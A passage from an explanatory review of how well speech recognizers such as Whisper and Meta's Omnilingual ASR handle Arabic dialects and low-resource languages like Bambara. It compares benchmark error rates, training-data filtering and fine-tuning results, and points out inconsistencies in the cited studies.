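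### Why the rule may fail for dialects

Each point on Radford and colleagues' plot represents a whole language, tested on sentences read aloud carefully. Nobody can draw the same plot for the dialects of Arabic or German without a count of training hours by dialect, and there are reasons to expect that it would look different.

A dialect can benefit from training data in the standard language. Galician has fewer than nine hours in Whisper's training data, yet its error rate is slightly lower than that of Arabic, which has 739. This is probably because Galician closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish, which together have nearly 20,000 hours. A dialect that shares most of its words with a well-supported standard language could likewise do far better than expected from its own hours of data.

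But training on a closely related variety can also make recognition worse. When Chen and colleagues increased the data for a model of fixed size, most languages improved but some got worse, which they attributed to interference from similar languages, such as the effect of Chinese on Cantonese. Extra hours of standard speech might similarly help a model with the sounds of a dialect while making it more likely to write the standard word. We can't tell which effect is larger from the number of hours for the language as a whole.

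The best direct evidence on dialects is about how far they are from the standard variety. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested speech recognizers from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 33 varieties of seven languages, including eight varieties each of Arabic and Spanish. They measured how much each variety's vocabulary overlapped with that of the variety the models handled best. For multilingual models, this overlap had a correlation of −0.70 with the relative increase in WER, so varieties that shared more words with the best-handled variety tended to have smaller increases. The correlation with the number of speakers was weaker, at −0.30, and not statistically significant.

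Part of that −0.70 may come from spelling. Kantharuban and colleagues calculated the overlap from the test data, so a dialect whose transcribers spelled shared words differently would look more distant and also get a higher error rate. The result still fits other findings on Arabic. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on other dialects helped little with North African speech, while Levantine and Gulf Arabic were close to each other.

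Kantharuban and colleagues also studied how much dialect data would close the gap, but in translation models, not speech recognizers. A small amount was enough in some cases and made little difference in others, depending on the model and the direction of translation. They concluded that there was no single remedy.

### The filter that matched speech to text

Before training, Radford and colleagues removed pairs of audio and transcript that looked wrong, partly by checking whether the two were in the same language. A detector built from an early version of Whisper and a set of speech recordings labelled by language predicted the spoken language, and a separate program predicted the language of the text. Clips for which the two predictions matched could be used as examples of transcription. The team left out the rest, except those with English text, which became examples of translation.

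These rules suggest two consequences for dialects, though both are inferences and not measurements.

First, the filter would keep dialect speech with standard-language captions. For example, if a Syrian television drama has Modern Standard Arabic subtitles, the filter would identify both the speech and the text as Arabic and keep the clip. Whisper would then learn to write *mādhā turīd* when an actor says *shū biddak* (both mean "what do you want?").

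The filter would also remove dialect speech that the detector misidentified as another language. Moroccans often mix French into their Arabic. If the detector labelled a clip of this speech as French and its captions were in Arabic, the filter would drop the clip from the training data, even if the captions were perfectly accurate.

The detector made mistakes of this kind on a large scale. Whisper's training data has only 73 hours of transcribed Welsh speech but more than 8,000 hours of Welsh translation data, the fourth-largest amount of any language and more than for Russian, Spanish or French. Radford and colleagues found that most of this translation data was English speech with English captions. Because the detector had labelled the speech Welsh, it didn't match the language of the captions, and the exception for English text put the pairs in the translation data.

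That means at least 4,000 hours of English were mislabelled, or about 1% of the English data. The loss hardly matters if the errors were spread evenly across all English speakers, but if they fell mostly on a few accents, they could have removed a large share of the little data those accents had. Radford and colleagues don't describe the speakers, so we don't know whether they were Welsh people speaking English. The mistake came to light only because of the exception for English. Arabic speech that the detector mislabelled would have been dropped from the data unnoticed if its captions were in Arabic.

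*Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper's language detection was right for 100% of Midwestern American speech but only 61.4% of Malaysian-accented English. Whisper learned its language labels from the detector used to filter its training data, so the filter may well have had a similar bias.

Another check could have removed some dialect data. After training a first model, the team manually inspected large sources with high error rates and removed the poor ones. A large channel of accurately captioned Moroccan comedy would probably have had a high error rate, and it would have been kept only if the inspector could tell that the captions were accurate.

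### Omnilingual ASR

Meta took a different approach with Omnilingual ASR, a family of models it released in November 2025. The models cover more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had a speech recognizer. The encoder first learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, and the full models then trained on transcribed speech in 1,690 languages (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Omnilingual ASR*). The paper gives the total for transcribed speech as 120,710 hours, but the parts it lists add up to about 177,700. Meta also paid for new recordings in hundreds of languages, with native speakers talking freely in response to questions about everyday life.

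Keren and colleagues also changed the emphasis without recording anything, by choosing how often the model practised on each language. Within each dataset, they drew clips from a language with probability proportional to

(n / N)^β

where n is the amount of speech in that language and N is the amount in the whole dataset. With β = 1, a language with 16 times as much data comes up 16 times as often. With β = 0.25, the value they chose, it comes up only twice as often. They used a similar formula to balance the datasets against one another. In tests on a smaller model, the two adjustments together cut the average CER from 26.4% to 23.1% on languages with under 10 hours of data. Languages with more than 50 hours did slightly better too.

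The method requires knowing which variety each clip belongs to. Whisper's developers could not have used it to favour Moroccan over MSA, because all their Arabic clips had the same label. Some of Meta's labels were also unreliable. When Meta asked speakers of 206 languages to check small samples of the new recordings, they found wrong language codes in 20 of the languages. Keren and colleagues single out Arabic as especially difficult.

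Their main comparison with Whisper large-v3 gives the average CER across the languages that Whisper supports in each test set.

| Test set | Languages | Whisper large-v3 (%) | Largest Omnilingual model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fleurs | 81 | 22.6 | 5.6 |
| Common Voice 22 | 76 | 55.6 | 6.4 |
| MMS-Lab | 66 | 30.9 | 1.0 |

Whisper is slightly more accurate than Meta's Omnilingual ASR on the eight European languages of Multilingual LibriSpeech, for which it had plenty of training data, and far less accurate elsewhere. But the comparison favours Omnilingual ASR, because it was trained on other recordings from the same collections and Whisper was tested zero-shot.

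In another Meta experiment, leaving Fleurs out of a smaller model's training data raised its CER on Fleurs from 12.0% to 21.0%. If the largest model's CER rose in the same proportion, it would go from 5.6% to about 10%, still less than half of Whisper's. A few languages that Whisper can barely transcribe also inflate its averages, but the largest Omnilingual model did better on 65 of the 81 languages in Fleurs, including 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken. Neither the averages nor these counts give a separate figure for Arabic dialects, on which other teams have since tested the model.

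The amount of training data still matters within Meta's own system. The largest model had an average character error rate (CER) of 3.1% on languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% on those with fewer than 10.

### No Bambara and a little Bambara

Bambara, one of the main languages of Mali, is among the languages with the least training speech. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on an hour of studio audio of one man reading the Malian constitution. The recording is clean and the spelling is standard, so noise and slang can't explain the models' errors.

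| Model | Bambara in training | WER (%) | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | none | 106.8 | 60.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | none | 121.1 | 75.1 |
| Meta's MMS | a little | 61.1 | 14.7 |
| Largest Omnilingual model | a little | 62.6 | 15.1 |
| Whisper large-v2, further trained on Bambara | yes | 59.2 | 25.9 |
| Best model by WER, from RobotsMali | yes | 46.8 | 16.0 |

All five Whisper models in the test had a WER above 100%, and so did two NVIDIA models that had no Bambara in their training data. Omnilingual ASR and MMS, an earlier Meta model covering more than 1,000 languages, did far better. Diallo and colleagues conclude that even a "negligible amount" of Bambara in training can change the results drastically.

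The Meta models also differ from Whisper in their design and in the millions of hours of untranscribed speech used to train Omnilingual ASR, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Bambara data. Comparing the two versions of Whisper large-v2 comes closer, since the second is the same model with Bambara training added. Its WER is 48 points lower. Neither adding more languages nor using a larger model substituted for Bambara training. A Bambara model from RobotsMali with 114 million parameters had a WER of 48.3%, well below that of Meta's largest model, which is more than 60 times its size.

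Many of the remaining errors are minor. Bambara builds long compound words, and models often write one as two words, which raises the WER far more than the CER. This is why MMS gets about 61% of words wrong but only 15% of characters. Whisper's character error rates of 61% and 75% are too high to come mainly from spacing errors.

Most dialects are in a better position than Bambara was, because a model that wasn't trained on a dialect has usually been trained on its standard language. A Jordanian talking to Whisper will use many words that also occur in MSA, which the model can transcribe correctly. It will have difficulty with the other words, because its training data may have included very few examples of them, or examples whose captions gave the MSA word instead.

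## The 2023 test of Whisper on Arabic accents and dialects

In August 2023, Talafha and colleagues published the first systematic test of Whisper on different kinds of Arabic. Earlier tests of multilingual recognizers had mostly used Modern Standard Arabic, or MSA (Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed, 2024, *To Distill or Not to Distill?*). The team ran Whisper large-v2 on MSA, on MSA with an Egyptian accent and on seven dialects. They then trained it further (fine-tuning) on some of the same collections to see how much that helped.

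Whisper's error rates were much higher on dialects than on read MSA, and later tests support that finding. But a year later, the same research group got very different figures for several dialects. Some numbers in the 2023 study's text also don't match its tables. Where they conflict, the figures below come from the tables.

### The recordings

For plain MSA, the team used three versions of the Arabic part of Common Voice, with 50, 88 and 89 hours of speech. Volunteers record the sentences, and at least two other users check each recording. Some of the sentences are Quran verses, which are in Classical Arabic, the older written language.

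Fleurs supplied the accented speech, 4.39 hours of Egyptians reading MSA.

Three more collections come from the Multi-Genre Broadcast challenge (MGB), a series of speech recognition competitions. MGB-2 has about 1,200 hours of programmes from the television channel Al Jazeera, around 70% in MSA and the rest in various dialects. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (Hussein, Watanabe and Ali, 2021) reports that nearly two thirds of it is conversation. The organizers took the transcripts from the channel's website. *The MGB-2 Challenge* (2016) reports that the transcripts' quality varied significantly, and that conversations with overlapping speech and dialect caused the most trouble.

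MGB-3 contains Egyptian Arabic speech. The organizers took the first 12 minutes of 80 YouTube videos in seven genres, from comedy and cooking to TEDx talks (Ali, Vogel and Renals, 2017, *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild*). That adds up to 16 hours, not the 4.8 hours that Talafha's team gives as the total. Competitors used those 4.8 hours to tune their systems, and another 6 hours form the test set.

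MGB-5 does the same for Moroccan Arabic with 93 videos. Talafha's team gives its size as 10.2 hours, but that is only the training part, from 69 videos. Hussein and colleagues list 1.4 hours of test speech, from 14 videos, so a single noisy video or hard-to-follow speaker can noticeably shift the Moroccan error rate.

Neither dialect has a fixed spelling, so the organizers had four people transcribe each clip, each using the spelling they thought right. ISLRN's *MGB-5 Moroccan Dialect* (2019), an entry in a registry of language datasets, lists all four as Moroccan.

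The last collection, AraYouTube, was new, and the team used it only for testing. It consists of soap operas in Algerian, Jordanian, Palestinian, Emirati and Yemeni Arabic, which trained native speakers transcribed.

The gap between Whisper's scores on Fleurs and MGB-3 reflects the change from read speech to talking as well as the change in dialect. The same is true of the gap between its scores on LibriSpeech and the African American interviews.

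### Cleaning the text before scoring

Before scoring, the team removed punctuation, vowel marks and everything in Latin letters from both texts. They also simplified some letters that Arabic writers often interchange and converted Eastern Arabic digits to Western ones.

Removing the vowel marks matters most for MSA. Many Common Voice transcripts include them, but Whisper usually leaves them out, as most Arabic writers do. Waheed and colleagues later measured the effect on large-v2's WER.

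| Collection | Text as written (%) | Letters simplified (%) | Vowel marks removed too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 47.1 | 39.4 | 19.4 |
| Fleurs | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| MGB-3 (Egyptian) | 52.4 | 46.6 | 43.5 |
| MGB-5 (Moroccan) | 85.2 | 83.6 | 83.0 |

With the text as written, Egyptian YouTube speech is only about 5 points worse than Common Voice. After cleaning, the gap is 24 points. The cleaned figure is the better one, because hardly any Arabic reader would count a missing vowel mark as a mistake. (The 2023 text says that results improve *without* removing the marks, which must be a slip.)

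Deleting Latin letters could have the opposite effect on Moroccan speech, which includes French words. If a transcriber wrote a French word in Latin letters, the cleaning step removed it from the reference. A model that wrote the word in Arabic letters was then penalized for adding it, although the speaker had said it. The team doesn't report how often this happened.

### Error rates without further training

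| Collection | Speech | WER (%) | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleurs | read MSA, Egyptian accent | 11.56 | 3.74 |
| Common Voice 6.1 | read MSA | 15.93 | 5.69 |
| Common Voice 9.0 | read MSA | 19.20 | 6.59 |
| Common Voice 11.0 | read MSA | 19.41 | 6.76 |
| MGB-2 | broadcasts, mostly MSA | 34.74 | 17.75 |
| MGB-3 | Egyptian, YouTube | 43.53 | 21.87 |
| MGB-5 | Moroccan, YouTube | 82.97 | 49.12 |

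The accented recordings have the lowest error rate of all, but that doesn't mean an Egyptian accent makes MSA easier to recognize. Fleurs and Common Voice contain different sentences, and the Common Voice volunteers have accents too. Isolating the effect of accent would require recordings of people from several countries reading the same sentences. The team warns that the Fleurs test set is very small. It is also unclear whether Whisper had trained on any of it.

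The team also describes the Fleurs result as close to a human baseline of 4%. This is hard to accept, because Whisper's error rate is nearly three times as high and the team gives no source for the 4%. Hussein and colleagues had two professional linguists transcribe three hours of Al Jazeera programmes, about 90% in MSA, and their transcripts differed by 10.4% to 12.6%. People would probably do better on carefully read sentences, but nobody in these studies measured that.

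On the dialect videos, Whisper did worse than older systems built for the purpose. The best entry in the 2017 MGB-3 competition, from Aalto University in Finland, had an average WER of 37.5% against the four Egyptian transcripts. Hussein and colleagues' model had 56.2% on the Moroccan test, measured the same way. Both had trained on at least about a thousand hours of Al Jazeera audio and then on videos from the same collection as the test. Whisper was tested zero-shot, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but it shows that a much lower error rate was possible on the same recordings.

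Talafha's team also compared Whisper with XLS-R, a multilingual successor to wav2vec 2.0 that needs further training before it can write text. They report that Whisper, with no further training, beat a fully trained XLS-R on every dataset, but XLS-R failed to learn anything useful from MGB-2, MGB-5 and Fleurs at the settings they used, so the comparison covers only Common Voice and MGB-3. On MGB-3, XLS-R had a higher WER than Whisper (55.12% against 43.53%) but a slightly lower CER (21.06% against 21.87%). Adding a small language model trained on Egyptian transcripts reduced XLS-R's CER to 19.60%. XLS-R has no decoder, and the version tested was about a fifth of Whisper's size.

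### One transcript or four

Part of the error on Egyptian and Moroccan comes from spelling. Ali and colleagues compared the four Egyptian transcripts and found that any two still differed by about 13% after cleaning. An Egyptian who transcribed these videos accurately would therefore have about the same error rate when scored against another Egyptian's transcript.

The MGB organizers therefore also scored each system against all four transcripts at once, counting a word as correct if any transcriber had written it that way. For Moroccan, the same output from Hussein and colleagues' model had a WER of 56.2% when scored against each transcript separately and averaged, and 33.8% when a match with any transcript counted.

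Talafha's team reports an ordinary WER and doesn't mention the other method. Whisper's 82.97% WER on Moroccan would presumably fall if a scorer accepted all four spellings, but it would probably stay very high because the CER is 49%. Two Moroccans who spell a word differently usually agree on most of its letters, so spelling differences alone would rarely make half the characters wrong.

### The five soap-opera dialects

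On AraYouTube, Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 51.92% on Palestinian, 72.80% on Jordanian, and about 103% on Algerian, Emirati and Yemeni. The team concluded that Whisper, without fine-tuning, "fails on all unseen dialects".

The following year, Waheed and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 study, tested large-v2 on five soap-opera sets again and got quite different results. The recordings are almost certainly the same, because the hours given in the text of the 2023 study closely match theirs for four of the dialects. The text leaves out the fifth, Palestinian.

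| Dialect | Clips, 2023 | WER, 2023 (%) | CER, 2023 (%) | Clips, 2024 | WER, 2024 (%) | CER, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian | 1,111 | 51.92 | 19.42 | 1,097 | 51.1 | 22.3 |
| Jordanian | 1,000 | 72.80 | 58.95 | 2,671 | 42.3 | 17.0 |
| Emirati | 2,000 | 102.83 | 83.48 | 3,701 | 63.8 | 38.2 |
| Yemeni | 1,000 | 102.66 | 81.26 | 2,283 | 77.3 | 45.5 |
| Algerian | 840 | 103.44 | 81.94 | 815 | 106.4 | 71.7 |

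The WER barely changed for Palestinian and Algerian, the two dialects for which both studies scored about the same number of clips. For the other three, the 2023 study used a round number of clips (1,000 or 2,000), which suggests that the team scored only some of those it had.

An unlucky choice of clips isn't enough to explain the change, however. If 2.37 of the 4.42 hours of Emirati speech had a WER of 103% and the whole set had 64%, the remaining two hours would need a WER of about 19%. Whisper gets about that on read MSA, so it is hardly believable for an Emirati soap opera. The two runs may also have used different decoding settings, or the team may have corrected clips paired with the wrong transcript, but neither study includes these details. Waheed and colleagues describe the recordings as private, so outsiders can't check.

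Results on the older collections are similarly unstable, except for read speech, where the 2024 figures are within half a point of the 2023 ones, at 19.9% on Common Voice 11 and 11.4% on Fleurs. Large-v2's WER rose from 43.53% to 53.0% on MGB-3 and from 82.97% to 99.2% on MGB-5, although Waheed and colleagues' separate comparison of cleaning methods, shown above, has the 2023 figures for both. On MGB-2, it fell from 34.74% to 26.5%. The results are consistent enough to conclude that large-v2 makes several times as many errors on Moroccan videos as on read MSA, but not to treat 83% or 99% as its exact error rate on those videos, or 103% as its exact rate on Emirati and Yemeni.

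A WER can pass 100% only if the model adds more words than it gets right. Mishearing every word without adding any gives exactly 100%. The 2024 score of 63.8% means Whisper got at least 36% of the Emirati words right. If it got the same share right in 2023, it must have added at least 39 words for every 100 the actors said.

### Invented captions and shared vocabulary

The Emirati and Palestinian transcripts contained random and repetitive sentences. The phrase "subscribe to the channel" appeared 206 times in the Emirati transcripts and 152 times in the Palestinian ones, and the team attributed it to leaked training data.

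The phrase doesn't account for the high error rates. It appeared in up to 14% of the 1,111 Palestinian clips and 10% of the 2,000 Emirati ones, yet the Palestinian WER was half the Emirati one. Even if the phrase replaced everything the actors said in 206 different Emirati clips, it would add only about 10 points to the WER, so most of the 103% Emirati WER must come from other errors.

Talafha, Abu Alhassan and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *Context-Aware Whisper for Arabic ASR Under Linguistic Varieties*, also found the phrase in a later Whisper model's output for Al Jazeera clips, most of which are in MSA, so it is not specific to dialects.

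The 2023 team proposed that Whisper did better on Jordanian and Palestinian because these dialects share more vocabulary with MSA than the other three do, but they didn't measure the overlap. Their figures fit this explanation badly. Jordanian and Palestinian are close neighbours, so Whisper should do about equally well on both, but the WER was 21 points higher for Jordanian than for Palestinian, and the CER was three times as high. The 2024 figures fit much better, with the lowest error rates for Jordanian and Palestinian, followed by Emirati, Yemeni and Algerian. Kantharuban and colleagues' results on shared vocabulary also support the explanation.

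AraYouTube is better suited than the MGB collections to looking for an effect of vocabulary, since all five of its dialects come from the same kind of programme. But this order could also arise because Whisper had more training data in Levantine Arabic, the group that includes Jordanian and Palestinian. Nobody can separate the two explanations without counts of the training data by dialect.

The 2025 study offers a further but weak argument for shared vocabulary. Its researchers gave Whisper a sentence similar to the one in the clip as a hint, and attributed the improvement to words that Levantine shares with MSA. But the WER fell only slightly more for Jordanian (4.9 points) than for Algerian (3.9), and it fell most for Emirati (6.7).

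It is also uncertain how well soap operas represent everyday speech. Waheed and colleagues warn that they are more theatrical than ordinary conversation and contain background music and laughter tracks. This might make them harder to transcribe, though actors also tend to speak clearly and follow a script. All six systems in the 2017 Egyptian competition had their lowest error rate on drama out of seven genres, so drama may be relatively easy. The Aalto system's WER was 28.7% on drama and 51.4% on comedy in the same dialect. The test set had only four drama videos, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Whisper might do worse on Yemenis chatting at home than on Yemeni actors.

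### Fine-tuning by the hour

Talafha's team next fine-tuned large-v2 separately on each of the older collections, using 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours of a collection's training speech where it had that much, and then all of it. They started from the released model each time and tested each fine-tuned model on held-out speech from the collection it was trained on.

| Training speech | Common Voice 11 | Fleurs | MGB-2 | MGB-3 (Egyptian) | MGB-5 (Moroccan) |
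|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.41 | 11.56 | 34.74 | 43.53 | 82.97 |
| 1 hour | 17.98 | 12.64 | 21.93 | 34.23 | 61.46 |
| 2 hours | 16.55 | 11.32 | 25.02 | 33.26 | 59.58 |
| 4 hours | 15.47 | 11.09 | 24.43 | 32.02 | 56.24 |
| 8 hours | 14.90 | – | 21.69 | – | 54.98 |
| 16 hours | 13.92 | – | 21.57 | – | – |
| all | 13.28 | 10.36 | 15.49 | 31.39 | 53.82 |

The first hour of Moroccan speech reduced the word error rate (WER) by 21.5 percentage points, and the remaining nine hours reduced it by only 7.6 more. Egyptian followed the same pattern, with smaller reductions. On read Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the first hour gave less than a quarter of the total reduction.

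An hour of speech is too little to teach a model a dialect's vocabulary. At the soap-opera actors' pace, it contains only about nine thousand words, many of them repeated. So much of the early gain probably comes from learning how to transcribe this kind of recording, for example writing down what people say instead of an MSA version, and stopping when the speech stops. Learning the transcribers' spelling presumably helps too, but it can't be the main reason for the gain on Moroccan, where the first hour also cut the CER from 49.12% to 26.71%.

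More training data didn't always help. With MGB-2, two hours of data gave a worse result than one. The team suggests that MGB-2 mixes several dialects and that a small sample may not match the test set. Chance could also explain the result, because they report only one training run at each size. With Fleurs, training on one hour of data made the model slightly worse.

The team also fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on all the training data. Its WER on the Egyptian test was 49.68%, still worse than that of the large model without fine-tuning. On the Moroccan test, the fine-tuned small model did better, with a WER of 73.98% compared with 82.97% for the large model.

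In the text, the team mistakenly attributes the Moroccan result after full training, 53.82%, to MGB-3, the Egyptian dataset, and compares it with 13.92% for Common Voice. The correct Egyptian figure is 31.39%, so the error makes Egyptian look much harder for the model than it is.

### Fine-tuning on standard Arabic

The team fine-tuned large-v2 on more MSA, using Common Voice 11, to test whether Whisper struggles with accents and dialects simply because it had too little Arabic training. They then ran the fine-tuned model on Fleurs and on the Egyptian videos.

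| Fine-tuning | Common Voice 11 | Fleurs | MGB-3 (Egyptian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.41 | 11.56 | 43.53 |
| Common Voice 11 | 13.28 | 16.85 | 55.31 |
| Common Voice 11, then Fleurs | 15.15 | 10.16 | – |
| Common Voice 11, then MGB-3 | 22.43 | – | 31.59 |

The extra training lowered the WER by 6 points on read MSA but raised it by 5.3 points on the Egyptian-accented speech and by 11.8 points on the Egyptian dialect.

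Two mistakes in the text exaggerate these effects. The team compares the 55.31% on MGB-3 with a zero-shot score of 31.39%, but 31.39% is the score after fine-tuning on Egyptian. The zero-shot score is 43.53%, so training on MSA did about half as much harm as the text implies. The team also compares the 22.43% WER on Common Voice 11 of the model trained on MSA and then on Egyptian with 15.93% for Whisper without fine-tuning, which is Whisper's score on Common Voice 6.1. Whisper's score on Common Voice 11 is 19.41%, so the model got worse at MSA by 3 points rather than 6.5.

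Training on MSA before Egyptian did not help. The model trained on both had a WER of 31.59% on the Egyptian videos, and the one trained only on Egyptian had 31.39%.

The experiment doesn't quite show that MSA training damages dialect recognition, because the model also got worse on the accented recordings, which are themselves MSA. Common Voice is a narrow collection of people reading single sentences, some of them religious, so the model may have adapted to it at the expense of everything else. A fairer test would use a wider range of standard speech.

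Waheed and colleagues came close to running that test when they fine-tuned large-v2 on Common Voice 11 together with the Al Jazeera broadcasts of MGB-2. This time the WER fell from 11.4% to 9.8% on Fleurs and from 53.0% to 48.9% on the Egyptian videos. The harm to accented MSA in the 2023 experiment therefore probably came from how narrow Common Voice is. But the average WER on the five soap-opera dialects rose from 68.2% to 93.2%, and all five got worse, even though nearly a third of the Al Jazeera speech is in dialect.

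Talafha's team didn't release its fine-tuned models. For *Casablanca* (2024), a later benchmark of Arabic dialects, researchers had to train new ones by the same method before they could test them on other dialects.

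## Larger Arabic benchmarks and newer models, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, four research teams built Arabic benchmarks covering many more dialects than the 2023 study. All four tested Whisper large-v3 without further training, so the benchmarks show how the same model performs on different recordings of the same dialect. Its results vary widely. On Syrian Arabic, its word error rate (WER) is 14% in one benchmark and 59% in another.

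### Actors, callers, readers and people describing pictures

The oldest of the four, *Casablanca*, has 48 hours of speech from television series on YouTube, in eight dialects from Mauritanian to Yemeni. Native speakers chose the episodes, and 27 annotators transcribed clips with one clearly audible speaker. The annotators used their everyday spelling, so the Jordanians variously wrote "I sent it to her" as one, two or three words. The test set has an hour of speech per country. After text normalization, large-v3 averaged a WER of 63.0%, ranging from 39.7% on Jordanian to 85.7% on Mauritanian. Large-v2 averaged 63.2%, so the improvements OpenAI reported for large-v3 barely helped on these dialects.

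Sullivan and colleagues built Arab Voices, published in January 2026, from 31 existing datasets. Its test set has about an hour of speech for most dialects, but the sources vary by dialect. Nearly all the Moroccan test speech comes from the YouTube videos of MGB-5, nine tenths of the Iraqi speech is telephone calls, and two thirds of the Levantine speech comes from MASC, a collection of captioned YouTube videos.

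For *Bulbul*, Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues (2026) had 275 people from 11 countries read sentences aloud. They took the sentences from social media, private chats and older datasets, and removed slang. For seven countries they used the "white dialect", a neutral variety that mixes regional features with widely understood Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and avoids very local words. This probably makes the sentences easier for a model trained mostly on MSA. Some participants also read MSA and Classical Arabic sentences in their own accents.

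For *ALMIEYAR*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe pictures. Coordinators in each community, themselves native speakers, chose images of local culture such as food, clothing and festivals. Speakers talked for 30 to 60 seconds at a time about the tradition in the picture, the people or objects, the background, the colours and mood, and what the scene meant. They sent their recordings to a Telegram bot, which returned a draft transcript from Google's speech recognizer. The speaker corrected the draft and a coordinator checked it. This produced 13.7 hours of new speech in 17 dialects, including Ahwazi, an Arabic dialect of Iran that no earlier benchmark covered.

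Speakers correcting a draft from Google's system may leave its spelling in place wherever it looks acceptable, which would give an advantage to any system that spells the same way.

### A measure of how dialectal a transcript is

Sullivan and colleagues used ALDi (Arabic Level of Dialectness) to estimate how dialectal each transcript is. ALDi, a language model fine-tuned on annotated online comments, scores a sentence of Arabic text between 0 and 1. A score below 0.11 counts as MSA, 0.11 to 0.44 as a little dialect, 0.44 to 0.77 as mixed, and anything higher as mostly dialect.

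They ran ALDi on the transcripts of 28 datasets. In MGB-2, the collection of Al Jazeera programmes, 24.5% of the utterances scored above 0.11, but only 1%, about 11 hours of speech, scored above 0.77. MASC was also mostly MSA. The telephone calls were largely dialectal, except for one Yemeni set, and so were the Egyptian and Moroccan YouTube collections. Results from their MSA-or-dialect classifier had a correlation of 0.91 with ALDi's. When a native speaker checked 90 sentences, ALDi was right on 91% of them. Most of its mistakes were low scores for strongly dialectal sentences.

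Because ALDi works only on text, it can't detect a dialect pronunciation that the spelling hides. It also gives a low score to dialect speech transcribed in MSA. For captioned videos such as those in MASC, a low score could mean that the speech was formal or that only the caption was formal.

ALDi helps explain an odd result in Arab Voices. Large-v3 had a WER of 14.3% on Syrian, slightly better than its 15.6% on MSA, but 53.8% on Palestinian, which is closely related to Syrian. MASC has far more Syrian than Palestinian speech, so the Syrian clips probably come mostly from MASC and the Palestinian ones from *Casablanca*'s television series. Of the 14 models Sullivan and colleagues tested, 13 had error rates on the Syrian clips within three points of their error rates on MSA. At least some of the models should have done much worse if the clips were full of Syrian words, so the transcripts are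 more likely to be mostly formal Arabic.

### Whisper and Omnilingual ASR

Meta's Omnilingual ASR comes in two main designs, one with a language-model decoder and one with only an encoder. The table gives WERs in percent on the Arab Voices test set for the largest model of each design, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Variety | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual, with language model | Omnilingual, encoder only |
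|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 15.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| Levantine | 32.5 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| Egyptian | 35.7 | 34.8 | 45.6 |
| Yemeni (Sanaa) | 59.1 | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| Gulf | 105.1 | 68.4 | 71.7 |
| Algerian | 116.9 | 86.3 | 78.0 |
| Iraqi | 119.9 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Moroccan | 120.4 | 103.8 | 81.8 |

The Omnilingual language-model version had a lower error rate than large-v3 on MSA and all 14 dialects, though the difference on Egyptian was under one point. Meta trained it on new recordings from many Arabic dialects, including Moroccan and Algerian, and on public datasets. Sullivan and colleagues could not find a full list of those datasets, so the training data may include some of the collections the test draws on.

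Large-v3's WER was above 100% on nine of the 14 dialects, a sign of many added words. The encoder-only model never went above 100%. Its output is tied to the frames of sound, so it can't keep producing text long after the speech has ended. It had the best score of the three on Moroccan and Algerian, but its character error rate (CER) on Moroccan was still high at 53%.

OpenAI's paid online model GPT-4o-transcribe did best of the 12 systems on ALMIEYAR, with an overall WER of 34.9%. Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-4B had 41.1%, the Arabic system Fanar-STT-LF 45.9% and Whisper large-v3 49.5%.

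*Bulbul* is the only one of the four in which people read both dialect and formal Arabic for the same project. Large-v3's reported average WER was 53.8% on the dialect sentences and 19.2% on the formal ones, though the 11 country figures for formal speech average 18.1%. The Omnilingual language model averaged 41.7% and 13.3%. The gap between dialect and accented standard speech therefore remains when people read both aloud, though part of it must come from the lack of a fixed dialect spelling. For Moroccan speakers, large-v3's WER was 71.7% in dialect and 18.4% in formal Arabic.

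Only one person per country read the formal test sentences, so the evidence on accents is limited. Large-v3 had a WER of 34.2% on the Sudanese reader and between 12% and 24% on the others, but the difference could come from the accent, the voice or the microphone.

### Systems released since

In October 2026 the Dubai company EchoNova AI compared its own Arabic recognizer with 11 others on 120 hours of MSA and eight dialects from Egypt, the Gulf and the Levant. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's model had the lowest error rate. The company built the test and ran every system, so the comparison among the other 11 is more useful than its own model's ranking. The dialect averages and ratios in the table are calculated from the results for each dialect.

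| System | MSA (%) | Egyptian (%) | Lebanese (%) | Average of eight dialects (%) | Dialect average ÷ MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.8 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 2.9 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.0 | 14.3 | 31.7 | 22.4 | 2.8 |
| IFM Jais-ASR | 7.8 | 16.6 | 30.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-Transcribe | 7.6 | 17.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
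| Whisper large-v3 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 45.4 | 34.8 | 2.4 |

The newer systems make far fewer errors on dialect than Whisper does, but they have improved even more on MSA, so dialect speakers still get 2.5 to 3 times as many errors as MSA speakers. The company's testers also helped the online systems by requesting a new transcript, up to three times, when one was extremely long. They didn't do this for Whisper.

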